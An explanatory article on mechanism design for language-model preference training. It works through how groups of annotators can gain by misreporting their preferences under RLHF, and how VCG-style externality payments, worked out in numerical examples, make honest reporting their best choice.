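# Pricing and payment mechanisms for groups of annotators in language model training

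## What does it mean to price a group's influence on a language model?

Pricing a group's influence on a language model means attaching a payment to the effect of that group's preferences on the model's responses. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt and then draws one. After the main training run, the organisation behind the model (the provider) usually adjusts these probabilities so that responses people like come up more often. People differ in what they like, so when several groups supply preferences for one shared model, each group shifts the probabilities towards the responses it likes, and often away from those another group likes. The provider announces in advance a rule that uses the groups' reported preferences to determine both the trained model and a sum of money for each group.

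The theory behind such rules is mechanism design, a branch of economics that studies situations where the people who hold the relevant information also have a stake in the outcome. A provider cannot observe what a hospital wants from a medical assistant, so it has to ask, and the hospital knows that its answer will change the model. If the hospital can get a better model by overstating its wishes, the provider should expect it to do so. Payments are one way to remove that incentive.

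### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual way to get preferences into a model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. First, the provider trains a model to answer questions instead of just continuing text. It then collects human judgements and uses them to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score. Finally, it trains the language model to produce responses that score well.

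To make each judgement, an annotator typically reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. People cannot put a meaningful number on a paragraph of text, but they can reliably say which of two they prefer, as Rawat (2026) observes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. To turn these picks into scores, the provider assumes that the chance of picking one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores, along an S-shaped curve (the Bradley-Terry model). If the scores are equal, each response has an even chance. A response that leads by 0.5 wins about 62 comparisons in 100, and one that leads by 1 wins about 73. The provider then fits the reward model by searching for the scores that make the annotators' actual picks as probable as possible. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method became standard, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts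 in this step, according to Lambert.

That curve depends only on the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score for a prompt leaves the predicted picks unchanged, so comparisons cannot measure how much anyone likes a response in absolute terms. This is harmless as long as the scores are used only to steer training, but it matters once somebody has to compare them with amounts of money.

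In the last step the model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the high scorers. Without a brake this goes wrong. The reward model only approximates what people like, and enough optimisation will turn up degenerate responses that score well because of its errors. Providers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the trained model departs from the initial model, meaning the model as it stood before preference training. The standard penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Write p₀(x) for the initial probability of a response x and p(x) for its trained probability; the divergence is then the average of log(p(x)/p₀(x)) over the trained model's responses, and it is zero when the two models agree. Training maximises

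average reward − λ × KL divergence from the initial model,

where λ is the penalty weight. A large λ keeps the model near its starting point, and a small one gives the reward more room.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Most of the pricing schemes in the next few sections are designed for the older arrangement, because they compute payments from the reward model's explicit score.

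### Why several groups would share a model

In ordinary RLHF, the provider pools everybody's comparisons and fits one reward model. Rawat points out that when annotators disagree, this already weighs them against each other. The weights depend on technical choices such as how the provider sampled the comparisons and which loss function it used. The alternative, called multi-objective RLHF, is to keep one reward model per group and combine them openly during training. Researchers have mostly worked on better algorithms for this, assuming that the provider already knows what each group wants.

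Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, drop that assumption. They imagine a platform that sells fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) to several groups at once, such as the departments of a company or hospitals in the same city with different specialisations. These groups share core values but differ in focus. One hospital might care most about accurate warnings on drug interactions, another about explanations that a frightened parent can follow. Fine-tuning a separate model for each group would be expensive, and privacy concerns over the data may also be an obstacle. The groups therefore commission one model and split the cost, and they can pay different shares because their preferences differ.

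This is a potential market, and Sun and colleagues describe it that way in their 2025 NeurIPS paper. The scenario also depends on the groups being fairly alike, because a group whose wishes clash badly with everyone else's has good reason to leave and pay for its own model.

### Groups, reports and utility

Sun and colleagues formalize this scenario, and the rest of the subject uses their definitions. A group is a set of people who share one reward model, and its size is the number of its members. Each group's reward model and size are private information. The provider knows an upper limit on group sizes but must otherwise rely on what the groups report.

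The provider first announces a training rule and a payment rule, which together form the mechanism. The training rule takes the initial model and the groups' reported reward models and sizes, and produces a trained model. The payment rule uses the same inputs to set an amount for each group. The groups then report, and they may misstate their reward model, their size or both. The provider trains the model, every member of every group gets access to it, and each group pays its amount once. The payment rule may always return zero, and most earlier algorithms for combining reward models fit the framework as that special case.

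What a group gets out of this depends on its valuation, the average score that its true reward model gives to the trained model's responses:

valuation = Σ p(x) × r(x), summed over all possible responses x,

where r(x) is the group's true score for x. If a model gives a response worth 1 with probability 0.7 and a response worth 0.5 otherwise, the valuation is 0.85. For a real model nobody can sum over all possible responses, so the provider would draw a sample and average the scores. The group's utility is then

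utility = size × valuation − payment.

The valuation in this formula uses the group's true reward model, while the trained model depends on the reported one. The incentive problem arises from this difference, because a group that reports falsely changes p(x) but still judges the result by its true r(x).

The formula also subtracts money from a reward score, so one point of average score for one member has to be worth one unit of money. Comparisons between responses don't determine the absolute level of the scores, so it has to be set by convention. Sun and colleagues require scores of zero or more and consider two normalisations, in which either a group's scores over all possible responses sum to 1 or its highest score equals 1. Both prevent a group from gaining influence by multiplying all its scores by ten. When scores must sum to 1, a group with a single favourite can give that response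 a score of 1, whereas a group that is happy with a thousand different responses has to divide the same total among them. When the highest score is 1, both groups can give a score of 1 to every response they like.

Neither convention accounts for how strongly a group cares about the outcome. If the highest score is set to 1, a group's ideal model is worth exactly one unit per member, whether the matter is life and death for them or a convenience. Only the number of members can make one group's stakes count for more than another's. That is a strong assumption for a scheme that charges money, regardless of whether a reward model measures preferences at all.

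The training rules that Sun and colleagues study choose the model with the highest regularised welfare:

regularised welfare = Σ size × valuation, summed over the groups, − penalty for departing from the initial model.

They call this quantity affine social welfare. The penalty, which includes its weight, can be the KL divergence or one of several related measures of distance. It is separate from the groups' valuations and can be read as the provider's own interest in keeping the model generally sound.

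Two properties make a mechanism attractive to participants: truthfulness and individual rationality. A mechanism is truthful (also called strategyproof or dominant-strategy incentive compatible) if an honest report gives each group at least as much utility as any other report, whatever the other groups report, so a group doesn't need to guess what the others will do. A mechanism is individually rational if a group that reports honestly never ends up with a utility below zero.

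Scores are never negative, so free training always satisfies individual rationality, and the condition can fail only if the provider charges. It requires only that a group's utility be at least zero, which is what the group would get with no model and no payment. An individually rational mechanism can therefore leave a group worse off than it would be with the initial model. The example at the end of this section includes such a case, even before any payments.

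### Who pays whom

Money can change hands around preference training in three ways, and writers on the subject do not always keep them apart.

Sun and colleagues describe a market in which groups pay a provider for influence on a language model's training. All the groups then use the same model repeatedly, on whatever prompts arise.

Bidders can also pay for influence on a single output. In *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024), advertisers compete to influence the reply to one user's question. In the paper's example, the user asks how to learn a musical instrument online, and the reply recommends one advertiser's lessons and another's app. Each advertiser has a reward function over possible replies, just as a group has a reward model. The provider weighs the sum of these rewards against closeness to a reference model,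 which represents the interests of the user, who does not bid. This objective is regularised welfare with every size set to 1. The provider generates a batch of candidate replies and draws one with adjusted probabilities, without retraining the model.

These two markets can overlap. In *LLM-Auction* (2025), another design for advertising, the provider fine-tunes a model once, offline, on example contexts, candidate advertisements and bids. The trained model then takes the advertisers' bids as part of its input, and the bids shift the distribution from which it samples its reply. Although this design involves training, advertisers still bid for influence over individual replies.

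In the remaining case, a provider pays annotators for their labour. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) gives a general model of this kind of problem that is not specific to language models. A principal, the party that sets the rewards, wants truthful reports from multiple agents over many rounds. It can base each reward on the reports received so far, and it tries to minimize the expected total payment while keeping the quality of the reports high.

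Groups and advertisers pay for influence, while a provider that hires annotators buys information. A hospital that pays for influence cares how the trained model turns out, so it may exaggerate its preferences. An annotator who judges responses for a fee may never use the model, so the more likely problem is a careless or invented answer. The provider cannot check a hospital's report of its own preferences against any outside fact, so it has to base payments on how the report changes the model and affects the other groups. It can sometimes check an annotator's answer against a fact that emerges later or against other annotators' answers, and make the pay depend on the result.

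Real annotators do not always fit this division. Rawat lists inattentive labellers alongside strategic and ideologically motivated ones, and someone who labels responses to push a political line wants influence while drawing a wage. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, allow for both motives by assuming that workers may misreport "to maximize their influence or payment". Their mechanism raises or lowers each worker's weight according to the worker's accuracy, with no payments for the reports. They classify the mechanisms of Sun and colleagues and of Soumalias and colleagues as payment-based. That describes the tool fairly, although a one-off contract among hospitals and an auction for each reply place very different computing demands on a provider.

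### A running example with two responses

The next few sections use an example small enough to compute by hand. A prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The initial model gives each a probability of 1/2, and the penalty is the KL divergence with weight λ = 1. There are two groups, both of size 1. Group 1 scores A at 1 and B at 0.5, while group 2 scores A at 0.4 and B at 1. Each group's highest score is 1, so the example follows the second normalisation.

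To find the trained model, suppose that the provider has already reached the maximum of regularised welfare. Moving a sliver of probability from one response to the other can then bring no further gain. So the summed reward of a response, minus the extra penalty that a little more probability on it would cause, must come to the same number for A as for B. For the KL divergence that extra penalty is λ × (log(p(x)/p₀(x)) + 1). Solving for p(x) gives

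p(x) ∝ p₀(x) × exp(S(x)/λ),

where S(x) is the sum of the groups' reported scores for x, each multiplied by the group's reported size, and the sign ∝ means that one divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. In words, a response's trained probability is proportional to its initial probability times the exponential of its summed rewards. Soumalias and colleagues use the same formula for advertisers and credit it to a 2007 paper by Peters and Schaal. Rawat, who gives the version for a single reward model, mentions a Bayesian reading in which the initial model is the prior belief about good responses and the reward is the evidence.

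With honest reports the calculation runs as follows.

| | Response A | Response B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Group 1's score | 1 | 0.5 |
| Group 2's score | 0.4 | 1 |
| Summed score | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Exponential of the sum | 4.055 | 4.482 |
| Trained probability | 0.475 | 0.525 |

The initial probabilities are equal and cancel, so A's share is 4.055 / (4.055 + 4.482) = 0.475. Group 1's valuation is 0.475 × 1 + 0.525 × 0.5, which is 0.738 when calculated with unrounded probabilities. Group 2's valuation is 0.475 × 0.4 + 0.525 × 1 = 0.715.

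The trained model has barely moved, because the two groups want opposite things with nearly equal force. Under the initial model, their valuations were 0.75 and 0.70. Honest joint training lowers group 1's valuation a little and raises group 2's by slightly more, so regularised welfare, which subtracts the penalty, rises only from 1.450 to 1.451. A model trained only on group 1's scores would give A a probability of 0.622, for a valuation of 0.811, while one trained only on group 2's scores would give A a probability of 0.354, for a valuation of 0.787. Each group therefore gives up about 0.07 by sharing a model, and sharing is worthwhile if a separate training run would cost the group more than that.

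Those private models also show how much each group could gain by pulling the shared model toward its own. The figure of 0.475 holds only if both groups report their true scores, and without payments either group can do better by lying.

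## How can a group gain by misreporting its preferences?

In the running example, group 1 could report scores of (1, 0) instead of its true (1, 0.5), still ranking A first but claiming that B is worth nothing to it. If group 2 reports honestly, the summed scores become 1.4 for A and 1 for B. The trained probability of A is then exp(1.4) / (exp(1.4) + exp(1)) = 0.599, up from 0.475.

Group 1 values this model at 0.599 × 1 + 0.401 × 0.5 = 0.799 under its true scores, up from 0.738. It would have valued a private model at 0.811, so misreporting one score recovers more than four-fifths of what it lost by sharing. Group 2's valuation falls from 0.715 to 0.641. Regularised welfare falls from 1.451 to 1.421, partly because group 2 loses more than group 1 gains and partly because the model moves further from the initial model, which raises the penalty.

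Group 1's lie works because the trained model depends only on the gap between the summed scores. The group prefers A by 0.5 but claims to prefer it by 1. Because the provider multiplies each score by the reported size, the group could get the same model by reporting its true scores and a size of 2.

Group 2 can exaggerate too, by reporting (0, 1). The table gives both groups' true valuations, with group 1's first.

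| | Group 2 honest | Group 2 reports (0, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 honest | 0.738, 0.715 | 0.689, 0.773 |
| Group 1 reports (1, 0) | 0.799, 0.641 | 0.750, 0.700 |

Each group does better by exaggerating, whatever the other does. When both exaggerate, the summed scores tie and training leaves the initial model unchanged. Group 1 is then slightly better off, and group 2 slightly worse off, than if both had reported honestly.

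### A lie that works whatever the others report

Sun and colleagues prove that the example is typical when training is free and the rule maximises regularised welfare. They leave aside lies about group size, which have an obvious appeal. A group that scores every response the same values every model equally, so it has nothing to gain from lying. But if a group's scores differ and its lowest score is above zero, it can always get a strictly better model by lying, and the same false report works no matter what the other groups report.

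The proof constructs that report. When the highest score has to equal 1, the group lowers the score of its worst response by a small amount and leaves the rest alone. The effect follows from the condition that holds at the maximum of regularised welfare, for every response x:

S(x) − f′(p(x)/p₀(x)) = μ.

Here S(x) is the summed score as before, f is the function that defines the penalty (λ y log y for the KL divergence), f′ is its slope, and μ is a number shared by all responses.

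The lie reduces S for the group's worst response, and that response must then lose probability. Suppose instead that it kept its probability or gained some. Its penalty slope would be at least as high as before, so μ would have to fall. S is unchanged for all other responses, so a lower μ would raise their slopes and, because f is convex, their probabilities. The probabilities would then add up to more than 1, which is impossible. Since the other responses have the same S as before and share the same μ, their probabilities all move in the same direction, and they must rise to make up for the worst response's loss. The lie therefore shifts probability from the group's worst response to responses that it likes at least as much, including some that it likes more.

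When scores have to sum to 1, the group instead shifts a small amount of score from its worst response to its best. The responses in between may then all gain probability or all lose it. If they gain, all the probability gained by other responses comes from the worst one. If they lose, all the probability lost by other responses goes to the best one. In both cases the group gains, because probability moves to responses it prefers.

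The argument works only if the penalty has a well-defined slope. Sun and colleagues' list of penalties also includes total variation, which adds up the absolute changes in probability and has a kink at the initial model. In the running example with that penalty and λ above 1, no scores the two groups could report would move the model, so neither could gain by lying. The theorem does hold for the KL divergence, the standard choice.

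### Groups that already score a response at zero

A group whose worst response already has a score of zero cannot lower it further. With only two responses, a group whose true scores are (1, 0) has no room to exaggerate. With three or more, the group can usually still misreport its scores for the responses in the middle.

To find it, Sun and colleagues work out how a group's true valuation changes when the group nudges its reported score for one response z. Up to a positive factor, the change is

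t(z) = Σ (r(z) − r(x)) × p₀(x) / f″(p(x)/p₀(x)), summed over all responses x,

where f″ is the curvature of the penalty function. The formula looks forbidding, but for the KL divergence f″(y) = λ/y, so each weight p₀(x)/f″ becomes p(x)/λ and the sum collapses to

t(z) = (r(z) − v) / λ,

where v is the group's valuation under an honest report. A group therefore gains by overstating any response that it likes better than what it gets on average, and by understating any that it likes less.

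Add a third response C to the example, make the three initial probabilities equal, and let group 1 score A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0. Suppose that group 2 has size 2 and wants only C. If group 1 reports honestly, it values the outcome at only 0.301. This is below its score of 0.5 for B, so it gains by claiming to like B as much as A, which raises its valuation to 0.318. Voters do the same when they back a compromise candidate to keep out someone worse. If group 2 wanted only A, group 1's valuation would be well above 0.5, and it would gain by understating its score for B. Whether a group gains by overstating or understating a score depends on what the others report, so it needs some idea of their preferences to misreport successfully.

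The theorem requires a smooth penalty whose curvature stays above some positive minimum. When the highest score has to equal 1, it also requires a response with a nonzero t and a group score strictly between 0 and 1. When scores have to sum to 1, overstating one response's score means understating another's. In that case, the same condition is enough if t is negative. If t is positive, there must also be a second response whose score is above zero but no higher than the first's. With the KL divergence, the trained model must also produce this second response less often than the first.

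These conditions are sufficient for a profitable lie but not necessary, so the theorem leaves open whether honesty is best where they fail. Sun and colleagues consider them highly likely to hold, which seems right for finely graded scores. In the three-response example, they fail if group 2 wants only C and has size 1, because group 1's valuation is then exactly 0.5, its score for B. A small change to any number makes a lie profitable again. Pass/fail scoring is a more serious exception, because a group that scores every response either 0 or 1 has no intermediate scores to misreport. If the highest score is fixed at 1 and the penalty is the KL divergence, the group's honest scores are its best report, because they already favor the responses it approves of as strongly as the limits allow.

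### Exaggerating without a ceiling

In these results, the cap on scores limits how far a group can exaggerate. Ordinary RLHF, which uses a single pooled reward model, has no such cap. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) calls this anonymous RLHF, because it ignores who made each comparison, and proves that overstating the intensity of one's preferences is always advantageous under it.

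They assume that an annotator's score for a response is a weighted sum of known features, and that the probability of an annotator picking one response over another follows the S-shaped Bradley-Terry curve, based on the gap between the two scores. They also assume that users later pose the same mix of questions that the annotators labelled, and that each annotator's share of the labels is the same on every question. Under these assumptions, the trained model benefits each person exactly as much, on average, as a lottery that draws an annotator at random for each question and copies that annotator's label. Each annotator thus controls a fixed share of the answers and would like all of them to be the response they prefer. But an honest annotator who scores response A 0.5 higher than response B picks A only 62 times in 100.

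The running example shows what a group can lose by honestly reporting a weak preference. Suppose both groups supply equal numbers of comparisons, and the model is trained on the pooled data with λ = 1. Group 2 labels honestly, while group 1 labels as if its gap in favour of A were larger than 0.5.

| Gap that group 1 acts on | Share of its labels for A | Trained probability of A | Group 1's true valuation |
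| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 (honest) | 62.2% | 0.488 | 0.744 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.543 | 0.771 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.674 | 0.837 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.677 | 0.839 |

Every increase in the gap helps group 1, but the gains shrink as its valuation approaches a ceiling of about 0.839, which no finite gap reaches. Group 1 therefore has no best report, because a larger gap would always be slightly better. When scores have to lie between 0 and 1, the group can report the end points themselves, so it does have a best report. In the example of summed scores, that report is (1, 0). Normalisation limits how far the group can exaggerate but does not remove its incentive to do so.

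How troubling this is depends on what counts as honest. In the model, a truthful annotator who slightly prefers A must still pick B 38 times in 100. Someone who always picks the response they prefer counts as exaggerating, though few people would call that lying. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the problem disappears if annotators always pick what they prefer. The only way to misreport is then to pick the worse response, which moves the model the wrong way, so the training rule becomes truthful. When annotators are nearly certain on every question, the paper also shows, the trained model is already close to the one they would get by always picking what they prefer.

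That reassurance assumes that the model chooses between two responses, as the annotators do. A language model usually has many possible responses, and training may push it towards whichever scores highest. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell that standard RLHF implicitly ranks responses by Borda count. Under this voting rule, an option earns a point each time a voter ranks a rival below it. A voter can therefore help a favourite by ranking its strongest rival last, even if every ballot is perfectly decisive.

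### How much damage one liar can do

Kleine Buening and colleagues study training methods that estimate a separate reward function for each labeler and then choose the best course of action outright, instead of shifting probabilities slightly. They describe each action by a list of features and each labeler by a list of weights. A labeler's score for an action is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the labeler's weight for that feature.

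In their first example, labeler 1 has weights (1, 0) and labeler 2 has (0, 1). Action a has features (1/2, 1/2) and action b has (3/4, 0). Labeler 1 scores a at 1/2 and b at 3/4, while labeler 2 scores them at 1/2 and 0. The totals are 1 for a and 3/4 for b, so a method that maximises total welfare picks a. Suppose labeler 1 instead reports (1, −1), pretending to dislike the second feature when it is indifferent to it. Its reported score for a drops to 0, which lowers the total for a to 1/2. The total for b is still 3/4, so the method picks b. Labeler 1's true utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and labeler 2's falls from 1/2 to 0.

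The incentive to lie is not limited to rules that add up welfare. The same false report also works against MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to protect whoever is worst off. If labeler 2 has weights (1/2, 1/2), it scores a at 1/2 and b at 3/8. With honest reports, the method picks a, where the lowest score is 1/2. If labeler 1 instead reports (1, −1), its score for a appears to be 0, and the method switches to b.

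Kleine Buening and colleagues' second example shows how much welfare can be lost to misreporting under Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that maximises total welfare while treating uncertain estimates cautiously. The example assumes unlimited data, so the caution has no effect. In a version with illustrative numbers, ten labelers each put a weight of 0.1 on the first of three features, an eleventh puts a weight of 1 on the second, and nobody cares about the third. Action a has features (0.9999, 0, 0) and action b has (0, 0.01, 0.99995). Honest reports give totals of 0.9999 for a and 0.01 for b, so the method picks a. If the eleventh labeler claims to care only about the third feature, with a weight of 1, b's reported total becomes 0.99995 and the method picks b. The eleventh labeler gains 0.01, but true total welfare falls from 0.9999 to 0.01. Making b's true benefit to that labeler smaller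 can bring the proportion of welfare lost arbitrarily close to 100%. The paper defines welfare as an average but uses a sum in this proof, which doesn't change the proportion lost.

This is a worst case in which the ten honest labelers have weak preferences and report them as weak, while the liar uses the full strength that the rules allow. If each person's scores were normalised so that their highest was 1, a would get a total of 10 from the ten honest labelers, b would get 1 from the liar, and this lie would fail. Such a cap can keep one person from outvoting everyone else, though it cannot make people honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that rules that remove the incentive to lie without using money reduce welfare.

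### Evidence from real annotators

These results come from proofs and arithmetic, and none of these papers documents an annotator or group that misreported its preferences to steer a real model. Sun and colleagues show false reports benefiting those who make them in simulations with Llama-2, but the researchers chose the reports. Kleine Buening and colleagues write that labelers "might systematically misreport preferences to amplify specific biases" but give no example. Wojtowicz and colleagues use the recorded choices of 2,387 annotators who compared language model responses, and treat those choices as sincere.

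The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that annotators are honest. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) observes that current practice largely ignores misreporting and averages the feedback. A provider that does this is unlikely to notice a strategic annotator.

A different problem is that annotators often have no firm preference to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two RLHF datasets and found inconsistent answers that leaned systematically in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and people failed to notice 91%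 of the swaps.

These findings make strategic reporting harder to detect, because data can be slanted without anyone being strategic. They also cast doubt on an assumption behind every theorem above, that the group knows its true score r(x) and may choose to misstate it. Someone who accepts a swapped answer as their own may not have a true score.

Wu also corrupted the training labels of reward models with 86 million to 2 billion parameters. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the reward signal but barely changed the standard accuracy measure. A provider that relied on that measure could miss many false labels, whether the annotators were careless or strategic.

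Most of this evidence concerns people who label responses for others. Groups such as the hospitals would commission a model for their own use and could take time over their reports. The only reason to expect these groups to lie is that they have an incentive to do so.

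## Which payment makes honest reporting the best choice?

The payment that removes the incentive to lie extends the rule of the Vickrey auction, in which bidders submit sealed bids for one item and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who values a painting at 100 and faces a best rival bid of 80 pays 80 whether they bid 90 or 1,000. Their bid decides only whether they win, and an honest bid wins exactly when the price is below what the painting is worth to them. In the lecture slides *Truthful Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization*, Markakis calls this auction ideal and looks for others that are also truthful, individually rational, welfare-maximising and quick to run. The price of 80 also equals the loss the winner's presence causes the others, since the rival would otherwise have had something worth 80. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism applies this principle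 to any collective choice. It picks the outcome with the highest total valuation and charges each participant for the loss their presence causes the others.

### Why plain VCG fails here

VCG assumes that the chosen outcome maximises the sum of the participants' valuations. The training rule maximises that sum minus a penalty, so Sun and colleagues cannot apply VCG directly.

In the running example, group 1 gains by misreporting if the provider trains with the penalty as before but charges group 1 only for the valuation that group 2 loses. Group 2 would get 0.787 from a model trained on its scores alone and gets 0.715 from the honest joint model, so group 1 pays 0.072 and keeps a utility of 0.665. If group 1 instead reports (0, 1), claiming to want only B, the response it likes less, the probability of A drops to 0.168 and group 2's valuation rises to 0.899. Group 2 now gets more than it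 would from a model trained on its scores alone, so the payment turns negative and the provider pays 0.112 to group 1. Group 1's own valuation falls to 0.584, but the money raises its utility to 0.696, more than it got by reporting honestly.

Group 1 gains by lying because this charge makes it better off when the two groups' total valuation rises, while the provider maximises that total minus the penalty. Total valuation is highest if the model always answers B. The penalty keeps the model from doing so, but group 1 can overcome the penalty by misreporting.

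The remedy is to include the penalty when calculating the harm that a group's report does. Economists call the resulting rule an affine maximiser. In *CS 6001*, a lecture course on mechanism design, Nath defines it as a rule that picks the outcome with the highest weighted sum of valuations plus an arbitrary term κ, which may depend on the outcome but not on anyone's report. Here κ is minus the penalty. The group sizes resemble Nath's weights, but his weights are constants that the designer sets, whereas a group's size is part of its private information and multiplies its own valuation in its utility.

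The penalty can also represent a real cost. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the KL term in RLHF as an adjustment cost for leaving the baseline distribution. On that reading, a group that moves the model away from its starting point creates a cost even if no other group minds.

### The externality payment and its proof

Take one group and hold the other groups' reports fixed. Let M be the model trained on all the reports, and N the model trained without this group's report. For any model, let O be the regularised welfare of the others: the sum of the other groups' size × valuation, calculated from their reports, minus the full penalty for that model. The externality payment is

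payment = O(N) − O(M).

Each group pays the amount by which its report lowers the regularised welfare of everyone else. Its report affects this payment only through the choice of model, M. In effect, the provider offers the group a list of models at prices determined by the other groups' reports, and the group picks one through its own report.

To see why honesty is best, write V(M) for the group's true size multiplied by its true valuation of M. Its utility is then

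V(M) − [O(N) − O(M)] = [V(M) + O(M)] − O(N).

The group cannot affect O(N), because the provider computes it without the group's report. The rest of the group's payoff, V(M) + O(M), is the regularised welfare of the whole community, calculated with this group's true preferences. The group therefore wants M to maximise this sum. If it reports honestly, the provider maximises exactly this sum. Any other report makes the provider maximise a different sum, and the resulting model can at best give the group the same payoff as honest reporting.

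The argument holds even if the other groups are dishonest. If group 2 exaggerates, its exaggerated scores are included in O, and honesty is still group 1's best reply. The argument also covers lies about group size, because a false size changes the utility only by changing M. But it assumes that the provider finds the true maximum, which is hard to do with a real language model, and that the objective is a sum from which one group's part can be separated.

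The payment is never negative, since N is by definition the model with the highest O, so O(N) is at least O(M).

Individual rationality takes one more step. When the group is honest, M maximises V + O, so M does at least as well on that measure as N does:

V(M) + O(M) ≥ V(N) + O(N).

Subtracting O(N) from both sides leaves the group's utility on the left and V(N) on the right. Scores are never negative, so V(N) is at least zero, and so is the utility. The inequality also shows that an honest group ends up at least as well off as if it had reported nothing and used the model produced by the others' reports for free, which is a stronger result than individual rationality. The proof does not show that the group ends up at least as well off as it would with the initial model.

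### The running example with payments

If group 1 had not taken part, the provider would have trained on group 2's scores alone. Group 2's valuation would have been 0.787 and the penalty 0.043, so O(N) is 0.7443. Under the honest joint model, group 2's valuation is 0.715 and the penalty is 0.001, so O(M) is 0.7137. Group 1 pays the difference, 0.031. Its participation lowers group 2's valuation by 0.072, but it also lowers the penalty by 0.042 because it keeps the model closer to where it started.

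The next table shows the outcome of several reports that group 1 could make while group 2 reports honestly. All figures come from unrounded values.

| Group 1's report | Trained probability of A | Group 1's true valuation | Payment | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1), no preference | 0.354 | 0.677 | 0 | 0.677 |
| (1, 0.75) | 0.413 | 0.707 | 0.007 | 0.699 |
| (1, 0.5), honest | 0.475 | 0.738 | 0.031 | 0.707 |
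| (1, 0) | 0.599 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 0.676 |
| (1, 0.5) with a claimed size of 3 | 0.711 | 0.855 | 0.263 | 0.593 |

When training was free, group 1 gained by falsely reporting (1, 0). That lie still gets it a better model, but the price rises by more than the improvement is worth to the group. Its utility is 0.676, slightly below the 0.677 it could get by claiming to be indifferent.

The peak is at the honest report because the price of extra probability on A there equals its value to group 1. Each extra unit of probability on A lowers group 2's score by 0.6, the gap between its two scores, and changes the penalty by log(p(A)/p(B)). The price is the sum of the loss to group 2 and the change in the penalty. At the honest outcome the logarithm is −0.1, so the price is 0.5 per unit, the same as group 1's true gap. If group 1 claims a gap of 1, the provider keeps adding probability to A until the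 price reaches 1 per unit, although group 1 values it at only 0.5.

By lying, group 1 loses 0.0307 of utility, from 0.7069 down to 0.6762. Regularised welfare falls by the same amount, from 1.4512 to 1.4205. This has to be so. A group's utility is true regularised welfare minus O(N), and O(N) does not move, so the liar bears the whole of the damage that its lie does to the common objective. (That the honest payment is almost the same number, 0.0306, is a coincidence of this example.)

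Group 2's payment is calculated in the same way. The total for group 1 and the penalty would be 0.781 without group 2 and is 0.736 with it. Group 2 pays the difference, 0.045, and keeps 0.670.

### Paying for distance

With the KL penalty the payment has a simpler form. The probability n(x) that N gives to a response x follows the exponential formula of the running example, with S₋, the summed score of the other groups, in place of S. Turned around, this says that S₋(x) equals λ log(n(x)/p₀(x)) plus a constant that is the same for every response. Put that into the others' regularised welfare under M, and the initial probabilities cancel:

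O(M) = O(N) − λ × Σ m(x) log(m(x)/n(x)),

where m(x) is the probability that M gives to x. The sum is the KL divergence of M from N, so

payment = λ × KL divergence of the trained model from the model trained without the group.

Under this penalty, a group pays according to how far it moves the model from where the other groups alone would have left it. Neither the direction of the move nor whether the other groups welcome it affects the price.

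For example, suppose two groups both score A at 1 and B at 0.5. With either group alone, the model would answer A with probability 0.622, the group's valuation would be 0.811, and the penalty would be 0.030. With both, the probability rises to 0.731 and each group's valuation to 0.866. Each group's presence therefore raises the other's valuation by 0.054 but also raises the penalty by 0.081, so each group pays the difference, about 0.026.

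This result is odd if the payment is meant as compensation for harm to other groups, since each group here helps the other and both are charged. The charge makes sense only if the penalty measures something worth protecting, such as the provider's interest in a generally sound model. The provider also chooses the penalty weight λ, and its effect on the prices is hard to guess. With λ = 0.5, the two identical groups would pay 0.034 each. With λ = 0.2, they would pay only 0.011 each, because one group alone then almost determines the answer and the second adds little.

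The KL form also shows that a small influence costs very little. Near N, the divergence grows with the square of the shift, so a group that moves the probabilities half as far pays roughly a quarter as much.

For a related reason, a group loses almost nothing by lying slightly. An honest report maximises true regularised welfare, and the welfare curve is flat at its peak. If group 1 reports 0.4 for B instead of 0.5, it loses 0.001. If it reports 0, the lie is five times as large and the group loses about 25 times as much.

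Sun and colleagues find the same pattern in a synthetic game with five groups and ten possible responses. They drew random preferences and group sizes 100,000 times and had group 1 use the lie from their theorem, which shifts some score from the worst response to the best. When they made the lie ten times larger, from 0.001 to 0.01, group 1's average gain in valuation grew about eightfold, while its average loss of utility grew about 77-fold. The payment made every size of lie they tried unprofitable on average, but the smallest lies lost very little. It would therefore do little to deter a hospital that had some outside reason to misreport its scores slightly.

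### Are there other truthful payments?

The provider can turn the first truthful payment into a second one by adding an entry fee of 0.1 for group 1, or a fee that rises with the scores group 2 reports. Group 1's report cannot change either fee, so its best report stays the same. Payment equivalence is the claim that any two truthful payments for the same training rule differ, for each group, only by an amount that does not depend on that group's own report.

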